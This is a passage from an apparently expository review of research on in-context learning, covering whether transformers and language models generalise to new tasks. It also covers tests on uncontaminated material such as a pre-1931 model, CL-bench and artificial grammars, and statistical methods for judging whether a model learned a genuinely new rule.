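The ReLU transformer was far less restricted. ReLU networks can reproduce linear functions exactly and approximate smooth curves closely, so a model confined to this family could still learn many kinds of functions. Being confined to the training family is therefore a severe limit only if the family is narrow. In an earlier version of the paper, Wang and colleagues note that this transformer was the best of the three on all four other families they tried.

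### A preference for the trained function with the lowest error

Those four families were square-root, cubic and linear-plus-quadratic functions, and neural networks with a different kind of hidden unit. Wang and colleagues also tested a transformer trained on all three original families. On each new family, this transformer did about as well as the best of the single-family transformers on that family.

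The formula for the list-based predictor shows how such a preference can arise even if every function on the list is wrong. Suppose the list contains two functions that are equally probable at first, and that σ² is 1. On the examples in the prompt, the first function has an average squared error of 2 and the second of 3. After ten examples their total squared errors differ by 10, so the odds in favour of the first are e⁵, or about 148 to 1. The predictor gives the first function a probability of over 99% even though it fits badly, because the only alternative on the list fits worse.

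Wang and colleagues prove a version of this for mixtures of linear tasks. In their version, a known task also gains weight if its training inputs resemble those in the prompt. The proof is less general than it looks because one of its assumptions, read literally, cannot hold for inputs with more than one number. Their calculations evaluate the formula for an ideal predictor and do not test a trained network. The experiments with trained transformers are better evidence than the proof or the calculations.

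The linear-plus-quadratic case is the most relevant to the combination view. The transformer was trained on both linear and quadratic functions, but its error on their sum stayed close to that of the best transformer trained on a single family of functions. Like Yadlowsky and colleagues' network with the line and the wave, it apparently did not add the two functions it had learned.

### Random rules in Llama 3's word codes

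Wang and colleagues tested Llama 3, with 8 billion weights, for the same limits. They sorted words into ten classes with a random linear rule that used 30 of the 4,096 numbers the model uses to represent each word. Llama 3 scored close to the 10 per cent expected from guessing, and Llama 2 failed in the same way.

A learner could find the rule only if the prompt was long enough. The rule has 300 weights, one for each pairing of a relevant number with a class. A label with ten possible values carries at most 3.3 bits, so ten examples carry at most 33 bits, far too few to determine 300 weights. But the prompts contained up to 1,000 examples, which could carry about 3,300 bits. Identifying the 30 relevant numbers takes about 250 of these, leaving roughly 10 bits for each weight. In principle, the longest prompts therefore contained enough information to recover the rule fairly well.

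Using that information is harder. As a rough calculation, suppose that the 4,096 numbers are independent and equally spread. After 1,000 examples, a simple linear method would be right about three times in four if it were given only the 30 numbers that matter, but less than one time in five if it were given all 4,096. A method that searched for a small set of relevant numbers could do much better than one in five, but it would have to be built on the assumption that such a set exists.

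Wang and colleagues' control does not separate these difficulties, because the small transformer that solved the problem had far fewer numbers per word and had also been trained on many rules of the same kind.

In another test, the tasks were to give a word's opposite, a country's capital, or a French or German translation, but the answers in the prompt were spelled backwards. Llama 3 spelled the query word backwards more often than the correct answer. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a preference for the more familiar of two unusual tasks. But reversing the answer takes an extra step, because the model has to find the answer first, so the result may reflect difficulty as much as familiarity. Language models also read text in fragments of several letters, which makes spelling any word backwards hard.

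### From part of a sphere to all of it

The experiment with a cone of arrows in the first section is from Goddard and colleagues, who asked how much of a family of tasks a network has to see before it can handle the rest. The tips of all possible arrows form a sphere in ten dimensions, and the training arrows cover a cap on it. A cone that extends 90 degrees from its axis covers half the sphere, and one that extends 180 degrees covers all of it. Each prompt had up to 50 examples, and the test arrows came from narrow bands at every angle from the axis.

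Networks trained on caps of less than about 120 degrees did well inside the cap but worse outside it. Networks trained on caps of about 120 degrees or more did about equally well everywhere, including on arrows pointing almost directly away from the axis. Adding noise to the labels moved the transition to about 135 degrees.

An ideal Bayesian predictor trained on the same cap could not do this. It assigns a prior of zero to arrows outside the cap, so they get no weight in its estimate. If the true arrow points directly away from the axis, the nearest arrow in a 120-degree cap is 60 degrees from it. A predictor that chose that nearest arrow would have an average squared error of 2 − 2·cos 60° = 1, no better than always answering zero. The networks did much better because, as in Raventós and colleagues' experiment, training had not turned them into the ideal predictor for their training distribution.

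The width of the cap matters because it determines how much knowing the cap helps a network. In a 15-degree cap, the axis is a good approximation to every arrow. Goddard and colleagues found that networks trained on narrow caps used such knowledge to beat least squares when the prompt was short. In a very wide cap, knowing the boundary hardly helps, so a specialised method has little advantage in training over one that works for any arrow. Networks trained on wide caps performed much like least squares.

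The untrained region was also smaller than the angles suggest. In ten dimensions, most directions are nearly at right angles to any given axis, so a 120-degree cap covers about 94 per cent of the sphere and a 135-degree cap more than 99 per cent. In three dimensions, a 120-degree cap covers only 75 per cent, but Goddard and colleagues found the transition at about the same angle, so high-dimensional geometry doesn't explain it. Still, the linear networks that generalised everywhere had trained on most of the space.

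In a variant where the functions were small ReLU networks, the transition came at about 60 or 135 degrees, depending on how the program drew their 12 parameters. A 60-degree cap covers only about 4 per cent of the possible parameter settings, but the trained network may have effectively seen a much larger share of the functions, because different settings can produce the same or very similar functions.

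Goddard and colleagues also trained 480 networks on caps of different widths with between 4 and 2,048 distinct arrows. The networks fell into three regimes:

- With few arrows, they fitted the training arrows but failed on new ones, even inside the cap.
- With many arrows from a narrow cap, they handled new arrows inside the cap but failed outside it.
- With many arrows from a wide cap, they handled new arrows everywhere.

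In the second regime, the network succeeds on new task instances, and in the third, it succeeds on a new task distribution. A researcher who varied only the number of training tasks could miss this difference, because a network can learn all the tasks in its cap and still fail on tasks outside it.

### Why both results can be right

Wang and colleagues conclude that transformers struggle to go beyond their training functions, while Goddard and colleagues find that they can do so. The findings are compatible because Goddard and colleagues test on a different part of the linear family from the one used in training, while Wang and colleagues test on functions outside that family.

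Least squares gives the right answer for every arrow on the sphere, including those outside the cap. In Goddard and colleagues' formal terms, the test changes which prompts occur but not the correct way to get from a prompt to an answer. A network that has learned least squares from a wide cap can therefore handle the other arrows without learning anything more. A quadratic function requires a different procedure, and training on linear prompts never rewards a network for learning one. So a network that passes Goddard and colleagues' test could still fail Wang and colleagues'.

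Transformers can therefore succeed on a new task distribution, at least when a procedure that works on the training tasks also works on the new ones. Calling both experiments "out-of-distribution" makes it unclear whether this condition holds in each.

### How the shape of the training distribution matters

More recent work tries to identify which new tasks a model can learn in context after training on a given distribution. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning*, Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2025) prove that a single attention layer without softmax can learn the part of a new function that lies in the span of its training functions. The span contains every function that can be built by scaling and adding them. Suppose half of the training functions are multiples of the first input, y = a·x₁, and half are multiples of the second, y = b·x₂. The trained layer can learn y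 = x₁ + x₂ from a long enough prompt, even though that function never occurs in training. A layer trained only on the first kind would answer x₁ and miss the x₂ term.

This layer generalises partly because it is simple. Its best weights depend only on how widely the training functions vary in each direction, so it cannot represent the fact that every training function used only one of the two inputs. A more powerful network could learn that fact and then fail on the sum, but GPT-2-style networks also succeeded in Kwon and colleagues' experiments. One was trained on multiples of three fixed cosine waves, one wave at a time, and then predicted blends of the three with negligible error.

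This seems to conflict with the failures on a line plus a wave and on linear-plus-quadratic functions. A blend of three fixed waves has only three unknown numbers, whereas Yadlowsky and colleagues' waves changed frequency with every prompt, and Wang and colleagues' sums had 40 unknown weights. It is unclear which difference matters, but transformers can evidently learn to combine known functions in some settings and not in others.

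A model can also fail on a new task that lies in the span of its training tasks. The arrows in even Goddard and colleagues' narrowest cap span all ten dimensions, yet networks trained on narrow caps failed elsewhere on the sphere.

Variety can also speed up training. Networks of this kind often make no visible progress for a long time before the error suddenly drops. In *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026) reproduce an earlier finding that the drop comes sooner when a network trains on several families together than on any one alone. For a simplified model with two overlapping groups of linear tasks, they show that the layer first learns what the groups share, which takes most of the time, and then quickly learns the rest.

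Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, study how often unusual tasks should appear in training. For an ideal Bayesian predictor, they bound the error after T examples by a quantity whose main term is proportional to

```
log( 1 / π(θ*) ) / T
```

where π(θ*) is the probability density that training gave to the true task. Take a task described by one number, and compare two training distributions with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For a task at 10, the logarithm is about 51 under a normal distribution. Under a Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which produces extreme values much more often, it is about 10. The second predictor therefore needs about a fifth as many examples to make this term equally small. For a task at 1, the normal distribution is slightly better.

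Their experiments with linear regression showed the same pattern. Training distributions with more extreme tasks gave better results on distant test tasks, but not when there were few training tasks, because a few draws cover a wide distribution poorly. Under the theory, the error on tasks with a prior of zero does not shrink to zero as the number of examples grows. Goddard and colleagues' wide-cap networks are an exception, since they had not become the ideal predictor the theory assumes.

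### From small transformers to language models

The main lesson for language models is that a real transformer need not share the limits of an ideal predictor. Language models use the same kind of network, so a prior of zero on a new task doesn't rule out their learning it either. Their training may still lead them to more specialised methods.

The specific thresholds don't apply to other setups. The number of tasks needed varied with network size, the number of inputs and the training settings, and the angle at which the transition occurred varied with the noise and the type of function. Enlarging Raventós and colleagues' small network raised the number of tasks it needed, so larger models don't necessarily need less task variety.

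A harder problem is that ordinary text is not divided into tasks. Raventós and colleagues say it is unclear how to sort text into tasks and measure their diversity, and Yadlowsky and colleagues have the same doubt about task families and mixtures. They also tried to train a network on their one-input functions in a format closer to a language model's, converting each number into one of a fixed set of symbols. The network barely learned the training problems, so they could not repeat the test.

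Azizian and Hasan suggest that text with a long tail of rare tasks may improve in-context learning. Kwon and colleagues attribute the apparent successes of large models on new tasks to the variety of their training data. Both suggestions are plausible, but neither group tested its own on text.

If language models behave like Wang and colleagues' mixed network, they should treat an unfamiliar mapping as if it belonged to the closest family they know, and their errors should level off where that family stops fitting. How much this would limit them depends on which families they learned in training. A model that knew only families as narrow as linear functions would fail at most new tasks. A model that had learned something as flexible as the ReLU family could learn a huge range of mappings from examples, and a test with simple functions might never reveal its limits.

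## Tests on material that cannot have been in the training data

Small transformers trained from scratch lack everything that a language model learns from text. The alternative is to test a language model on material that its training text could not have contained. Private messages partly meet this requirement, but similar messages are common, and a corpus search can only rule out shared wording. Researchers have tried three other methods: training a model only on old text, making up the material, and generating it at random.

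These methods differ in what they keep out of the training data. A test can use new items that follow a familiar rule, new rules of a familiar kind, or a family of tasks that training did not include. Tests also differ in how the model learns the rule. If the prompt states the rule, the model only has to apply it, which is in-context learning in the broad sense that Lampinen and colleagues prefer. If the prompt contains only demonstrations, the model has to infer the rule, and the dispute over new tasks is mostly about this ability.

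| Test | Absent from training, or very probably so | Still familiar | How the prompt conveys the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python, for a model trained on text from before 1931 | All programming languages, apart from possible leaks | English, arithmetic, algebra, ciphers | Example programs |
| Invented laws, games and manuals | The invented details | Real laws, games and manuals | Mostly by stating them |
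| Invented languages | The particular rules | Descriptions of grammar, translation | By stating them |
| Strings from an artificial grammar | The grammar and the strings | Digits and letters, sequences with local patterns | Example strings |

### A model with an old training cutoff

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe training a language model with 13 billion weights on 260 billion tokens (words and fragments of words) of English text from before 1931. The text comes from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose the end of 1930 as the cutoff because works up to that date are in the public domain in the United States. Digital computers came later, so the model should know nothing about programming.

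Levine and colleagues tested whether such a model can learn to program from a prompt, using a set of Python exercises called HumanEval. Each exercise gives a function's name, its inputs and an English description of what it should do, and the model has to write the code. The prompt also contained other, randomly chosen Python functions as demonstrations, and the models had 100 tries at each exercise. Levine and colleagues compared a series of models trained on the old text with models of the same design trained on web pages, which include code.

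The models trained on old text solved far fewer exercises than their web-trained counterparts, but their scores rose slowly and steadily with scale. Levine and colleagues show the scores only in a chart whose axis ends at about 25 per cent, so the web-trained models were not strong at programming either.

Every correct program from the models trained on old text was either a single simple line, such as one that adds two inputs, or a small change to an example program. In one exercise, the prompt included code for a cipher that moves each letter five places along the alphabet, and the task was to write the function that reverses it. The model, talkie, copied the line that shifts the letters and changed a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions.

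That may be right, but one success in up to 100 tries is weak evidence. The line contains three plus or minus signs, and reversing one of them at random would produce the correct program a third of the time. A model that tended to copy the line with a small slip could easily find the answer by luck. The evidence would be stronger if talkie made this particular change in most of its tries, and rarely made it when the description asked for something else.

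Transcription errors cause part of the gap between the models and their twins. All the old text had to be transcribed from paper, and conventional software makes many mistakes. In controlled experiments, models trained on software transcriptions learned only 30 per cent as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts, and simple cleaning raised this to about 70 per cent. But talkie did about as well as its twin on tests of language understanding and numeracy, so the lack of code is probably the main reason for the gap on HumanEval.

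This test excludes more from the training data than any other in this section, because it removes all programming tasks and not just particular exercises. Text from before 1931 still contains related material, including algebra, symbolic logic, ciphers and step-by-step instructions, and a one-line program that adds two numbers is not very different from a formula. The successes are therefore best described as known operations written in a new notation. They are some evidence that a model can handle a new task distribution, but the evidence is weak while small changes to the examples can account for so much of the success.

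The absence of modern text is also less certain than Levine and colleagues suggest when they call models of this kind "contamination-free by construction". Modern text can get into the collection through misdated documents, or through introductions and footnotes in later editions. The researchers tried to remove it with a program that looks for anachronistic word sequences, but the program missed some. An earlier version with 7 billion weights had learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and his New Deal laws, and the 13-billion version learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Text on these subjects would not teach a model Python, but a filter that misses text from the late 1940s might also miss text from the 1970s, so it would be worth searching the collection for code.

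The conversational version of talkie may also have picked up modern knowledge or habits during training, because Levine and colleagues used one of Anthropic's Claude models to judge its answers and another to take part in practice conversations. So the base model is the better one to test.

A larger model would also be a fairer test, because demonstrations generally help large models more than small ones. In April 2026, Levine and colleagues were training a successor at about the level of GPT-3, which they hoped to release that summer. They estimated that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model like the original ChatGPT.

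### Invented facts and rules

Researchers can test any model on made-up material, even if its training data are secret. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this with CL-bench, a benchmark of 500 contexts and 1,899 tasks. Each context contains the documents needed for its tasks, such as the laws of a fictional country, the syntax of a new programming language or the manual for an unfamiliar product. Experts wrote the contexts, tasks and grading criteria, spending about 20 hours per context. Inputs average about 10,000 tokens.

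The experts invented only some of this material. They also altered real content, for instance by changing historical events or scientific definitions, and used specialised or very recent material that they expected to be rare in training data. Some of this rare material may still have been in the training data. For example, one grading criterion concerns the production budget of *Star Wars: The Force Awakens*, which is publicly known.

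As a check, Dou and colleagues gave a model the tasks without the documents, and it solved fewer than 1 per cent. This shows that the tasks depend on the documents, but it is weaker evidence that the content was new. A correct answer has to match many details of the documents, including names, labels and formats, so a model that knew the subject well could still fail almost every task if it could not see which details were required.

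When given the documents, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 solved 23.7 per cent of the tasks, the best result among ten models, which averaged 17.2 per cent. These scores look very low partly because an answer counts only if it meets all of a task's criteria, of which there are 16.6 on average. A model with an independent 92 per cent chance of meeting each of 17 criteria would solve about 24 per cent of tasks.

Later work confirms that many failures are near misses. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, found that GPT-5.1 solved only 22.6 per cent of the tasks but met 76 per cent of the individual criteria. It failed 281 tasks by a single criterion each, and counting those as solved would raise its score to about 37 per cent. In three-quarters of these near misses, the model broke a local requirement, such as a format, an order of steps or a prescribed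 label.

Models do better when they look for such requirements first. Zhong and colleagues had GPT-5.1 list the requirements it found in the documents, answer with the list in view, and then check and repair its answer, which raised its score to 28.1 per cent. Other methods helped by similar amounts:

- Qi, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Compile, Don't Memorize*, had models turn the documents into an explicit set of rules, along with code to check answers against them. Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, improved from 15.4 to 21.4 per cent.
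- *From Context to Skills* (2026) describes a method in which models build up written skills for each context. It raised GPT-5.1 from 21.1 to 25.8 per cent.

Judging these models by their direct answers therefore underestimates what they can learn from a document. The scores also come from older models, so they are a poor guide to how the best models of late 2026 would perform.

*CL-bench Life* (2026), a related benchmark, has 405 tasks involving everyday material such as group chats and activity logs. The best of ten models solved 19.3 per cent when the benchmark came out. In October, Qi, Hu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Ask Before You Answer* that four models, among them Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna, averaged 14.6 per cent when they answered directly and 21.0 per cent with a method that first turns the request into a list of requirements and questions. When answering directly, the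 models met 81 per cent of the criteria whose wording mostly appeared in the user's final request, but only 67 per cent of the others. Newer models evidently still overlook requirements, but everyday records contain no invented rules, so these results are weak evidence about whether models can learn new ones.

### Stated rules and rules inferred from data

In 1,700 of CL-bench's 1,899 tasks, the documents supply the knowledge, rules or procedures, and the model has to apply them. Zhong and colleagues traced the local requirements back to the documents and found that 71.6 per cent came from explicit statements and only 2.0 per cent from examples that implied them. Dou and colleagues describe the knowledge as new and the reasoning as something the model already has. A model that applies the laws of a fictional country has handled a new task instance, but it has probably read many real laws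 and arguments about how they apply.

The other 199 tasks are closer to learning from demonstrations. Some require the model to find a law in experimental or observational data, while others involve a simulated environment. The ten models solved an average of 11.8 per cent of these tasks, about 6 percentage points lower than in the other categories. Dou and colleagues conclude that models find it harder to infer laws from data than to apply laws stated in a document.

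The comparison doesn't isolate that difference, because these tasks also have longer inputs (16,700 tokens on average, against 8,300 to 12,200 in the other categories), and every model did worse as inputs got longer. Scores also varied widely within the category. GPT-5.1 solved 31.1 per cent of the tasks with experimental data, which is above its overall score, but only 16.8 per cent of those with observational data. A model also doesn't always have to discover a new law. One example concerns charged particles that spiral through a magnetic field, a motion that physics textbooks explain. The measurements in such a task are new but fit a known law, as in the tests with Friedman's published formulas.

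In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) gave models rules without demonstrations. Their prompts describe fictional languages that combine unusual features with some that no known language has. The correct output would be unlikely in ordinary text, so a model that relied on which words usually go together would tend to get it wrong. Some rules involve translating into a fictional language. Others test whether a model distinguishes an instruction to use something from a mere mention of it, or whether it can follow an instruction to give an irrelevant response when related words would be more likely.

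The tests covered GPT-4o, Llama, OLMo and Qwen, and Qwen ran both with and without written reasoning. Each model produced 50 outputs for each rule, and most rules came in three wordings in case a model was sensitive to phrasing. At least one model clearly followed every rule, and most models followed most of them. Some translations matched the answer key exactly, though performance varied a lot between models.

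These results are good evidence against the strong form of the "stochastic parrot" claim, that superficial patterns, such as which words occur together, can explain everything language models do. The selection view is harder to refute, because a model that can only combine known tasks could still follow a stated rule if the description broke the task into familiar steps, much as a written plan helped Tong and colleagues' networks.

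Choosing unlikely outputs also guards against only one form of contamination, in which a model repeats a sentence from its training text. That text may well include grammars of real languages, descriptions of invented ones, and puzzles that require translation by unfamiliar rules. Zimmerman and colleagues included OLMo partly because its training data are open, so other researchers could search them for close matches to a rule, but they could not rule out that the model had general practice at following such descriptions. The study therefore supports the claim that models can handle new rules of a familiar kind when the prompt explains them.

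### Strings from artificial grammars

Random generation can test the other ability, inferring rules from examples. Niu and colleagues' random sequences guaranteed new items, but the rule was often as simple as repeating what came before. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, used an artificial grammar, so the rules were unfamiliar too. Part of one grammar looks like this:

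```
A10 → 3 1                or   1 2 3
A11 → 6 5                or   6 4 5
A12 → 9 8 7              or   8 7
A13 → A10 A12 A11        or   A12 A11 A10
```

Each alternative has a probability of one half. For example, A13 could become A10 A12 A11, which could then become 3 1 8 7 6 5. Further rules combine such pieces into longer strings. Even the shorter complete strings involve 23 choices, so each has a probability of about 1 in 8 million. The prompt consists of strings from the grammar with a separator between them and contains no instructions.

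Ghosh and colleagues then compared the probabilities a model assigns to new strings that obey the grammar and to strings that break it. They made the incorrect strings by adding, deleting or replacing a single symbol in a correct one. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen correct string gets a higher probability per symbol than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1.

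The experiment covered 18 open models with 0.5 to 13 billion weights. With up to 32 example strings, average scores by model family ranged from 0.59 for Llama 3 to 0.78 for Qwen and Mistral. Larger models did not always score higher. The smallest Qwen model, with 0.5 billion weights, scored at least 0.75, while a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion scored less than 0.6.

Fine-tuning worked better than prompting in most models when both used the same number of strings, though prompting came close in Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Every model scored more than 0.99 after fine-tuning on enough strings, such as 512, which shows that these networks can represent the patterns. That score can't be fairly compared with the results from prompts of 32 strings.

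The best models learned something from the strings, since nothing else in the prompt indicated which strings were correct. But they may not have learned the grammar. Only 27 of the 81 possible pairs of neighbouring digits can occur in this language. For instance, a 9 is always followed by an 8, and a 4 by a 5. Replacing a digit at random usually creates a forbidden pair, so a model could catch most of these errors by learning which digits can follow which, without learning how the larger pieces fit together. Models have already been trained on many local patterns of this kind in ordinary text, such as dates, part numbers and code. A score of 0.78 is therefore evidence that a model can learn new local patterns from examples, but not that it has learned a nested grammar.

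A stricter test would use incorrect strings in which every pair of neighbours is allowed but whole pieces are in the wrong order. A model could detect those only by learning more of the structure than which pairs are allowed.

The choice of symbols also made a large difference. Ghosh and colleagues wrote the same grammars in digits, letters, and tokens that rarely appear in pretraining data. Qwen 2.5 7B learned worst from the prompt when the grammars used the rare tokens, and changing the symbols affected its learning more than changing the grammar did. Fine-tuning was much less sensitive to the choice of symbols. The difficulty may lie in the unfamiliar symbols rather than the rules, as it may in Niu and colleagues' tests with rare word fragments.

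The comparison with fine-tuning is also relevant to the claim by Dai and colleagues that a prompt acts like fine-tuning. Ghosh and colleagues compared the loss on each test string (a measure of how improbable the string is under the model) between the two methods. The correlation was positive but below 0.8, and it tended to fall as the number of examples rose. If the model learned in the same way under both methods, the correlation should not fall with more examples. Repeating the example strings in the prompt also made the results worse, whereas fine-tuning normally uses each example many times.

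The better pretrained models learned from strings produced by an unfamiliar grammar, whereas Xie and colleagues' networks had failed on new hidden Markov models, which produce a simpler kind of artificial language. These models may have succeeded because their training was far more varied, though the two experiments differ in many other ways.

Ghosh and colleagues also report a test of "out-of-distribution generalisation", in which both methods performed about equally. They taught a model one language and tested it on five others, made by changing between one and five rules of the grammar. The model did well only on the language closest to the original. But the examples all came from the original language, so no learner could have worked out the changed rules from them. The result mainly reflects how much the languages have in common. To test whether a model can learn a changed grammar from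 context, the prompt would have to contain strings from that grammar.

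## How to test for a new instance and for a new distribution

A score above chance on an unfamiliar task is hard to interpret until the experimenter has specified which tasks count as familiar and how well simpler methods would do. Experimenters can work out both exactly for a small network trained from scratch. They can follow the same procedure for a language model, but can only approximate the answers.

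### New relative to which tasks

Before testing, the experimenter should write down which tasks a test task must differ from to count as new, because a task can be missing from the list of training tasks and still come from the process that generated the list.

Nobody has a list of the tasks in a language model's training data, so the experimenter has to name a family of tasks and argue about whether training covered it. The experimenter can also train the model further on known data. In *A Framework for Quantifying How Pre-Training and Context Benefit In-Context Learning*, Song, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 on several datasets and tested it on a different one. The test task is new relative to the fine-tuning data, but pretraining may still have covered it.

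### Test tasks at increasing distance

Suppose an experimenter trains a small transformer to classify lists of ten random numbers into two classes. As in the experiments of Goddard and colleagues, each task is a vector w, and all the training vectors lie within 30 degrees of an axis. The class of a list x depends on whether w·x is positive or negative. Each prompt contains 50 demonstrations and names the classes with two words drawn at random from a fixed vocabulary.

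If two arrows are θ degrees apart, their rules give different answers on θ/180 of the inputs. The experimenter can therefore calculate how well a model could do on each test by applying the closest arrow from training, once the demonstrations have shown which word goes with which side.

| What is new | Test task | Best score from a familiar arrow |
|---|---|---|
| Label names | A training arrow, with two words that never served as labels | 100% |
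| Instance | An unused arrow inside the cone, 18 degrees from the nearest training arrow | 90% from the list of training arrows, 100% from the whole cone |
| Region of the family | An arrow 90 degrees from the axis, so 60 degrees from the edge of the cone | 67% |
| Family | Whether x lies within a fixed distance of zero | 50% |

Arrows fail the last test because an input and its negative belong to the same class, but any arrow assigns them to opposite classes and so is right about exactly one of the two. Linear rules fail on quadratic functions for the same reason.

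A test should change only one thing at a time, because if the inputs change along with the rule, a failure could be due to either. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) treats a change in the inputs as a separate problem, with its own bound on the error, and keeps the distribution of tasks fixed. Tasks can also fall outside the training data in more than one way, such as by length or by direction. Goddard and colleagues trained networks on arrows of length one and found that those trained on cones of about 45 degrees or more could also handle shorter arrows, although they needed much wider cones to handle every direction.

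Each step needs many test tasks, because one success or failure is a poor guide to a whole family of tasks. In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (2025), de Wynter reports that accuracy varied between formally similar tasks, in a large study that tried to account for memorisation, pretraining and changes of distribution. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning meets the mathematical definition of learning but has a limited ability to generalise to unseen tasks. Uneven accuracy is weaker evidence of limited generalisation than failure at a known distance from the training data would be, since any learner finds some tasks harder than others.

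### Is the score better than guessing?

Suppose the model answers 350 of 500 independent queries correctly, or 70 per cent. With two equally common classes, guessing would average 50 per cent, and the standard error under guessing is

```
√(0.5 × 0.5 / 500) = 0.022, or about 2.2 percentage points
```

A score of 70 per cent is 20 points above chance, or about nine standard errors, which rules out guessing. It doesn't show which kind of novelty was present, because the same calculation applies to every row of the table. For renamed labels, 70 per cent is a poor result, since using a familiar arrow would give a perfect score. For the arrow at 90 degrees, it is close to the best score possible with a familiar arrow. For the new family, no familiar arrow could explain the score.

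Even the first conclusion depends on the queries being independent. Suppose the 500 queries come from 50 tasks with ten queries each, and the model gets either all ten right or all ten wrong. The experimenter then has only 50 independent results, and the standard error is 7.1 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that accounting for related questions could more than triple the standard error in real benchmarks. Repeating a question also adds less information than asking a new one. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for these calculations, notes that most published evaluations still give no error bars.

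Trying several prompts and reporting the best one also raises the score that guessing can reach. Yauney and Mimno (2024) calculate in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning* that the best of ten random guessers would average 57.5 per cent on 100 two-class questions and about 53 per cent on 500. They tested six models of about 7 billion parameters on 16 tasks, with up to 200 prompts per task. The best prompt beat the usual chance level in 255 of 288 cases, but in 56 of those it did no better than the best of as many random guessers as there were prompts.

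### Five comparisons

After ruling out guessing, the experimenter can compare the model's score with the scores that simpler explanations predict. The scores below are invented, and all are for the arrow at 90 degrees on the same 500 queries.

| Comparison | Invented score | What the model rules out by clearly beating it |
|---|---|---|
| The model, with 50 demonstrations | 70.0% | |
| The same model without demonstrations | 50.4% | That it needed only the query and the label names |
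| The same model with shuffled labels | 51.2% | That it ignored how inputs and labels were paired |
| The nearest familiar arrow | 66.8% | That it only selected and renamed a known task |
| Copying the label of the most similar demonstration | 68.0% | That it only copied |
| Logistic regression on the same demonstrations | 88.0% | That it was no better than this standard method |

The model scored about 50 per cent without demonstrations, so it used them when they were provided. If it had scored 69 per cent without them, as it might on reviews labelled "positive" and "negative", the demonstrations would have added almost nothing.

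Shuffling the labels keeps the inputs and the number of each label but breaks the connection between them. In a small prompt, a shuffle can restore that connection by accident. With four demonstrations, two from each class, one shuffle in six leaves every label where it was and one in six flips them all. The experimenter should therefore average over many shuffles. Yauney and Mimno note that researchers have long tested ordinary classifiers this way, by retraining them on shuffled labels. A language model doesn't need retraining for this test because the shuffled labels go in the prompt.

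If the score stays high after shuffling, the model may be recovering a task from training, as Lampinen and colleagues say of the experiments with random labels. A fall is harder to interpret when the label words are arbitrary, because shuffling removes the information about which word goes with which class. The score would then fall to 50 per cent even if the model already knew the boundary between the classes. The first two comparisons therefore cannot show whether the model learned the boundary from the context or only learned which word names each class.

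### How the verdict changes

Comparing the model with the nearest familiar arrow does address that difference, and it makes the 70 per cent look much less impressive. The arrow gets 334 queries right, and the model gets 350. The gap of 3.2 points is about one and a half times the standard error of the model's score, so the model might have done little more than apply a rule it had already learned.

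The 166 queries that the familiar arrow gets wrong are more informative than the overall scores. If the model is right on 20 of those and on 330 of the other 334, it gives the same answer as the familiar arrow on 476 of the 500 queries and is almost entirely applying a known task. If it is instead right on 116 of the 166 and on 234 of the other 334, its total is still 350, but it is about 70% accurate on both groups. A model that applied the familiar arrow and made random mistakes could not produce this result, because mistakes that raised its accuracy on the 166 would lower its accuracy on the 334.

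That would be good evidence against selection, but the model might still be copying. Copying gets 340 queries right. If the model gets all of those right but only 10 of the other 160, it has very probably copied rather than worked out where the boundary lies. It has still done better than chance on a new task distribution, using a procedure that doesn't depend on the cone. The experimenter should try several measures of similarity before ruling copying out, because a poor measure makes copying look less accurate than it can be.

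Logistic regression, which fits a straight boundary between the classes, scores 88 per cent on the same demonstrations. The prompt therefore contained enough information for a much better score, and the model failed to use it. If logistic regression had also scored 70 per cent, a shortage of examples might have explained the model's result.

Suppose a second model scores 86 per cent, far above both the familiar arrow and copying, and almost equal to logistic regression. This would be strong evidence that the model has a general procedure for linear rules that works outside the region its training covered, at least at this angle. It would not show that the model can learn other families of rules, which requires the test based on distance from zero. Plain logistic regression would score about 50 per cent on that test because it can only produce straight boundaries, so a version that also receives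 the squares of the inputs would be a fairer comparison.

Lampinen and colleagues also suggest varying how the prompt conveys a rule and how the model has to apply it. For example, a tester could show a language model labelled inputs, then ask which of two new inputs lies further from the boundary between the labels. No demonstration contains an answer of that form, so copying a label would not help.

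Comparing a language model with known tasks is harder, because the experimenter cannot calculate the best score that any task from its training would give. The experimenter can instead list plausible rules in advance and score each one on the test queries. For the private messages, the list might include message length, topic and the use of exclamation marks. If the model beats every rule on the list, it did more than apply one of those rules. A critic can still propose another rule, which the experimenter can test on the same messages.

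### Measuring the distance between task distributions

Recent theory tries to replace these rough steps with a number. One common measure of how far a test distribution Q differs from a training distribution P is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

```
KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(task) · log( Q(task) / P(task) )
```

The measure is infinite if Q includes any task to which P gives zero probability. Suppose training uses the functions y = x and y = 2x equally often. A test on y = 4x and y = 5x is then infinitely far from training, and so is a test on y = 40x and y = 41x. The measure therefore cannot rank tasks outside the support of P, even though Kwon and colleagues prove that a model can succeed on some of them. The bound by Azizian and Hasan has a similar limitation.

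Song and colleagues use KL divergence to calculate how much pretraining data and how many demonstrations a Bayesian predictor needs to give the right answer. Their theorem assumes that, of all the candidate tasks, the test task is on average the closest to the pretraining tasks. It therefore doesn't cover a test task far from the pretraining tasks when other candidates are closer.

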